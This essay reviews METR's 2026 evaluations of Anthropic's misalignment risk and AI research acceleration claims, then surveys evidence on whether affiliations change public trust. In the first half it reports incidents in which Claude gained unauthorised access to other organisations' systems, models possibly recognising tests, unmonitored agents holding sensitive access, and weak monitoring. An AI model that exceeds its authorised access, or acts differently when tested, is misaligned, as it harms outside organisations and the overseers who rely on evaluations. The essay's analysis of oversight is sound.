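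METR's access terms changed during the year. In September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out "employee-like access" for six METR researchers. The table compares those terms with the terms for METR's main reviews that autumn.

| | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
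|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risk, 20 October | The private version of Anthropic's August risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| Two reports on the speed of research, 5 November | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact any non-public information, and redacted most of the key evidence |
| Terms announced on 15 October | Company laptops, offices, internal tools and conversations with staff | No veto, and redactions only in narrow categories set in advance |

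### The October review

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic concluded that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argued that the models were unlikely to be very good at acting in secret, that their known faults were unlikely to do great harm, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive faults. It also expected its safeguards to limit much of the harm if it was wrong.

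Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

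A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the method would also have missed a high risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessment finds low risk 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. That finding is then 1.5 times as likely when the risk is low, so someone who started at even odds should become only 60% confident that it is low. If the assessment found low risk only 10% of the time when the risk was high, they should become 90% confident.

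The review's reassurance also may not last, because it relies on the model's limited capabilities. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, but showing that a stronger successor is safe requires separate evidence.

The private report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

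Anthropic disclosed some of its bad news. It listed ways its assessment could be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, a problem Jacob Coxon described to Axios after he resigned. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) credited the company with volunteering alarming information, such as an episode in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

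METR had found a similar gap between conclusion and evidence in May. Anthropic had argued in a February report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) thought that the company's survey of how staff used a model provided little evidence of this, partly because the sample was too small. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, showed that the model could not do such research.

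### How fast Anthropic's models were improving

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress driven by AI itself. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold is based on a doubling of the baseline pace, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects such a doubling, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

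METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how close the company was. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and forecasts for future models, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that they lacked unrestricted access to internal systems. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

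In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applied only to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and gradable results. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding without that limit.

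Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main benchmark result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. But other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Anthropic's private data affected this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared rather than a lasting change in pace. The unreleased models made that reading much harder to defend. Academics had already noticed their lack of data. In January, *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Helen Toner works, described evidence on automated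 AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

Some well-informed outsiders had also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more in a public document about one of its models. This is a reason to listen to the company, but METR calculated its own figure from Anthropic's data, so the two estimates are not independent.

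### Why staff felt twelve times faster

In informal polls on Anthropic's internal messaging system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how this could be consistent with models improving only twice as fast. A model's capabilities depend on computing power and the methods for using it. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year and computing power still does, methods must now contribute three units for the total to double from two to four. Cotra allows for methods improving two to three times as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

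Finding better methods also takes labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling the pace would then take four (2²) or nine (3²) times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

The numbers 10 and 12 are close, but that only weakly supports either, since one comes from a very simple model and the other from emoji reactions. The calculation does show why an employee's honest account of their own speed is a poor guide to how fast the company's models are improving.

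### The public and private versions of the August report

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also compared what Anthropic had told the public in August with what it had written privately. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought that the company might plausibly have crossed its threshold by then and that the public report understated the acceleration.

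Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

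If the figure of 1.97 was right, the public statement was true, but it would also have been true at 1.2. A company working at 1.2 times its old pace makes about 14 months' worth of progress in a year, while one working at 1.97 times makes nearly 24. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic had some grounds for its wording. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. However, the public version omitted Anthropic's view that it might have. Scientific panels often rely on company documents, and anyone who relied on this one would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did.

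### Anthropic's reasons for the redactions

In November, METR could publish its main conclusions but not most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, responded on X that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. According to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites, he agreed that AI was accelerating the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

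The safety argument for the redactions has some merit, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger METR was assessing. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose each one served. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Relying on METR is still better than relying on Anthropic alone, because METR has less to lose from an unwelcome finding.

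### The statement of 10 November

Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors in a filing with the US securities regulator because it planned to offer shares. Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph in the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

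On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

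Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. An admission in a filing is more credible than one in a blog post because companies can be sued for misleading investors, but the threat of lawsuits also encourages them to disclose every risk they can think of. The filing does not identify the future models or quantify the acceleration the company expects, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

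Four days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's public report and the policy that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold. A skilled reader could therefore reach much the same answer without seeing the redacted evidence, but only because METR had published its conclusions.

### Evidence the company had not examined

Anthropic held evidence of one security incident in its own records for about seven months without recognising it. In July, it searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. These revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481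 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

People with access to the same data also disagreed about what it showed. METR's team was not unanimous about the rate of progress, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. An employee who tells a senator what the company knows may therefore be giving one side of an internal disagreement.

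METR accepted Anthropic's conclusions about risk in May, October and November, but each time it criticised the company's evidence or wording. METR's agreement does not prove that the risk was low, because METR depended heavily on Anthropic's information. The absence of a catastrophe does not prove it either, since a dangerous model could operate for months without causing one.

Anthropic is also only one company, and it chose to let METR review its safety claims. Developers that refuse such reviews may publish accounts that are more or less complete than Anthropic's. The heavy redactions in November may have been due more to the subject than to the company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. Apart from a few exceptions that METR noted in the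 text, none of the four redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

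## Whether an affiliation changes what people believe

People may listen to a speaker because of an affiliation without believing what the speaker says. To measure an affiliation's effect on belief, researchers have to show people the same work or words with and without it. Computer scientists ran a well-known experiment of this kind on their own peer reviewers in 2017.

### The same papers with and without names

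WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, had always let reviewers see who wrote each paper. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) tested the effect of hiding this information. They randomly divided 242 reviewers into two equal groups and showed authors' names and affiliations to only one. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and the conference software assigned each of the 500 papers to two reviewers from each group. The papers themselves carried no names, so reviewers in the first group saw the names only on the reviewing website.

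The team used the blinded reviewers' scores as a measure of each paper's quality. They then estimated how the authors' standing changed the odds that a sighted reviewer would rate a paper of a given quality "accept" or "strong accept".

| Who wrote the paper | Papers | Odds multiplier | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 90 | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 |
| A famous author (at least three earlier WSDM papers and 100 publications) | 81 | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 |
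| Someone at one of the top 50 universities for computer science | 135 | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the team's model, a paper of average quality with none of the characteristics they recorded had odds of 0.16, or a 14% chance, of a favourable score. Multiplying those odds by 2.10 gives 0.34, or a 25% chance, with a 95% range of 17% to 35%. The increase depends on the starting chance. A paper that began at 50%, for example, would rise to 68%.

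A company name helped a paper about as much as a 0.92 standard deviation improvement in its measured quality. But the experiment does not show that reviewers valued companies more than universities, because the difference between the two estimated effects is about as large as its standard error.

### Reasons to doubt the multipliers

The company multiplier may be too high because the blinded reviewers' scores were a poor measure of quality. Two blinded reviewers of the same paper often disagreed (their scores had a correlation of 0.38). If company papers were better on average, then among papers with equal blinded scores, the company papers would tend to be the ones the blinded reviewers had underrated. A sighted reviewer who ignored the names would still score them higher, and the model would wrongly attribute the difference to affiliation.

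Papers were also not assigned to reviewers at random. Sighted reviewers bid for about 20 papers each, compared with 25 for blinded reviewers, and they slightly favoured papers from top companies and universities. Some may have chosen a paper because they already admired the author's work. But Tomkins and colleagues think leaving the names off the papers themselves could have made the estimates too low.

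Two of the three researchers worked at Google, one of the four companies whose papers seemed to benefit. They recommended that future organisers seriously consider hiding authors' names, which would remove that benefit. Their recommendation makes it less likely that their employer's interests shaped the result.

An earlier experiment that Tomkins and colleagues describe avoids the problem of measuring quality, because every reviewer read the same text. Okike and colleagues sent an invented study to reviewers for an orthopaedics journal and showed only some of them the names of its supposed authors, two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Among the 119 people who completed reviews, those who saw the names were significantly more favourable. This is stronger evidence that names alone can change a specialist's judgement, though it concerns personal fame rather than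 employment at a company.

*The role of author identities in peer review* cites an observational study that also found a bias towards authors from top-ranked institutions, in this case at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper notes that other researchers have criticised the WSDM experiment's design and methods. Separating an institution's reputation from the quality of its papers is even harder in an observational study.

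Results also vary between fields. Tomkins and colleagues summarise a study of 1,498 economics papers in which hiding authors' names made no significant difference to those at the highest- and lowest-ranked institutions. Authors at mid-ranked institutions, and those outside academia, did better when reviewers could see their names. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* observes that controlled experiments are few and can reach incompatible conclusions, and *The present and future of peer review* calls such biases "highly sensitive to context".

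The WSDM figures are nearly ten years old. The company category left out OpenAI, and Anthropic did not yet exist. The reviewers were also judging whether research was good enough to publish, not whether a company was honest about danger.

### Whom the public trusts, and for what

Pollsters have asked the public about several kinds of trust. Someone might trust a company to build AI competently but not to admit its dangers, or believe a professor's warnings without wanting professors to run the industry.

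The most relevant survey asked people whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that Max Tegmark co-founded, commissioned it in autumn 2025. The full results, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that people most trusted AI researchers at universities or non-profits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. One respondent in five trusted nobody. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 69% named researchers at universities and non-profits or international bodies, and that AI companies and their leaders scored significantly lower.

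The institute campaigns for tighter regulation, but Anthropic, an AI developer with little to gain from publicising such a result, obtained a similar one. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a much larger survey by the polling company YouGov, in which AI companies came last when people were asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

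The public relations firm Edelman (2025) polled people in five countries on trust and AI. According to Fortune (2025), the poll covered trust "to tell the truth about AI", but the executives it covered were CEOs in general rather than the heads of AI companies. Two other polls, on who should be in charge, covered American voters (AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026) and British adults (Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision*, 2026).

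| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whom do you trust for guidance on AI safety? | University researchers, international bodies and non-profit researchers ahead of companies |
| Edelman, October 2025 | 5,000 people in five countries | Who will tell the truth about AI? | "Someone like me" twice as trusted as a CEO or government leader |
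| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI? | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, international bodies 20%, state and local government 19%, AI companies 15% |
| Teneo, early 2026 | 2,004 UK adults | Whom do you trust to manage AI's future? | Technology companies 29%, government 19% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | US voters | Who should lead on safety standards? | Government 62%, companies 24% |

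(The questions are paraphrased.)

The last three rows are about power rather than belief, and they show how much the answers depend on the question asked. American voters strongly preferred government-led safety standards, yet only a fifth of the people in Anthropic's survey trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI. Someone who distrusts both the government and the AI companies may still want the government to restrain the companies.

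Other polls measured whether people trust companies to use AI responsibly. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to the institute's summary. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a survey by Bentley University and Gallup in which 27% of respondents trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. That question covered all businesses, not just AI developers.

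Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that AI experts at colleges and universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly. A professor could therefore rate a paper from Google highly and still doubt Google's public statements about risk.

### Limits of the polls

High trust in scientists may not extend fully to AI scientists. In an earlier Edelman survey about innovations in general, 74% of people trusted scientists to inform them, compared with 51% for CEOs and 45% for government leaders (Fortune, 2024). But Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than they viewed climate scientists or scientists in general, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's announcement *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*. *Public perceptions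 of AI science and scientists* (2025), the paper behind that announcement, attributes the difference to a belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences.

The Future of Life Institute also quizzed its survey respondents on what AI can already do. The 15% with the lowest scores trusted AI company "executives and engineers" as much as researchers at universities and non-profits, and were more likely to want technology companies to decide how AI develops. A quarter of the highest scorers trusted nobody for guidance on safety.

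The survey also grouped executives with engineers, which hid any difference in how much respondents trust each group. A respondent may distrust the chief executive who sells a model but trust the engineer who tested it. The published results do not mention former employees. Anthropic's "independent experts" could include them, since someone who has left a company might seem as independent as a professor.

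All these polls took place before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Anthropic plans to repeat its survey, which could show whether trust in companies changed afterwards. However, the break-ins by AI agents that summer could also explain a change.

### Experiments that change the speaker

Polls record whom people say they trust. To test whether people act on that trust, experimenters can give randomly chosen groups the same message from different speakers.

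The closest published experiment concerns AI and the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups read a short text, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist, about either AI's environmental benefits or its energy use. The fifth read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

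| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | +20.4 points | +20.7 points |
| Energy use | −28.4 points | −30.4 points |

The figures show the difference from the group that read nothing, whose average rating was 8.5. The content of the message had a large effect, while the speaker made a difference of 2 points at most. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the speaker affected only one, a preference for AI-enabled fridges. With so many comparisons, that result could easily be due to chance.

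However, the experiment's design limited how much the choice of speaker could affect beliefs. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority. Neither speaker had an obvious financial interest in the message or any inside knowledge of an AI company. Comparing a professor with an OpenAI executive might show a much larger difference.

There is some weaker evidence about company leaders. In July and August 2026, the American research firm Engagious held focus groups with liberals and conservatives, who used dials to register their reactions as they listened. In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that this argument was "fairly convincing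 to liberals" but did not convince conservatives.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious thought the new script was much more persuasive but gave no effect sizes. The firm had also changed the argument, the evidence and other parts of the script, so the comparison cannot show how people would have reacted to the same account from Altman. It does suggest that a concrete event can persuade people who are not persuaded by executives' warnings.

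Other experiments on AI risk vary the message but not the speaker. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a British trial of 3,467 people, run by the Social Change Lab in March 2026, in which human extinction scored lowest for willingness to act. In Teneo's randomised test of arguments in favour of AI, only a promise of better public services measurably changed opinion, raising support from 45% to 56%.

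Coxon's thread passed 150 million views. This is more surprising because messages about extinction had done badly in trials. The thread may have spread because of who wrote it. But the trials measured willingness to act, and people can share a frightening post without intending to act on it.

No published experiment appears to have compared how much people believe the same AI safety warning when it is attributed to a professor, a current lab employee or a former one. Claims that former insiders are more or less believable than academics therefore lack direct evidence.

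### Speaking against a former employer

In polls, the public says it trusts university researchers more than AI companies, yet journalists have often given more space to people with company jobs. Part of the difference arises because editors, not poll respondents, decide whom to quote. Readers may also pay attention to speakers they do not believe.

The rest might disappear if people treat a former employee differently from the company. To accept a warning, a listener needs to think that the speaker both knows the subject and is being honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener makes these judgements independently:

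| Speaker | Chance of knowing | Chance of being honest | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company executive | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Professor | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Former employee | 80% | 80% | 64% |

This listener would tell a pollster that professors deserve more trust than companies, but would still find the former employee the most believable of the three. That ranking could easily change. If the listener suspected that the former employee wanted a book deal and lowered the chance of honesty to 60%, the former employee's figure would fall to 48%, below the professor's.

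People might rate former employees as more honest because those employees can lose money or friends by giving a warning. The focus groups are a poor test of this idea because Musk, Altman and Amodei still ran AI companies. They seemed to be speaking against their interests by warning about their own industry's products, and conservatives were still not convinced. But some listeners suspect that such warnings are a form of advertising, and a former employee who has given up shares is harder to accuse of that.

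A better experiment would give half the participants a short forecast warning about the danger of AI and the other half a reassuring one. It would attribute each forecast at random to a professor, a chief executive, a current lab researcher or a former one. If people give credit for speaking against one's interests, warning rather than reassuring should help the credibility of company staff more than the professor's. Participants would rate the speaker's knowledge and honesty separately, because speaking against one's interests should mainly raise the ratings for honesty.

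That design has eight groups. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers would need about 1,130 people in each group, or 9,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the professor's gain and another speaker's. Recruiting them would cost roughly $37,000 to $74,000, based on a budget in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for message tests in the US and UK, which is about $8 a person, or $4 if the 1,600 applied to each country.

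Researchers could add a second text that reports an event inside a company, such as a shortened safety test, and attribute it only to people who could have witnessed it. Comparing how much participants believe current and former company researchers on each text would show whether having left a company adds more credibility to a report of an event than to a forecast. The study could also ask participants whether they would share the text, to find out whether the speaker whose words people most want to share is the one they most believe.
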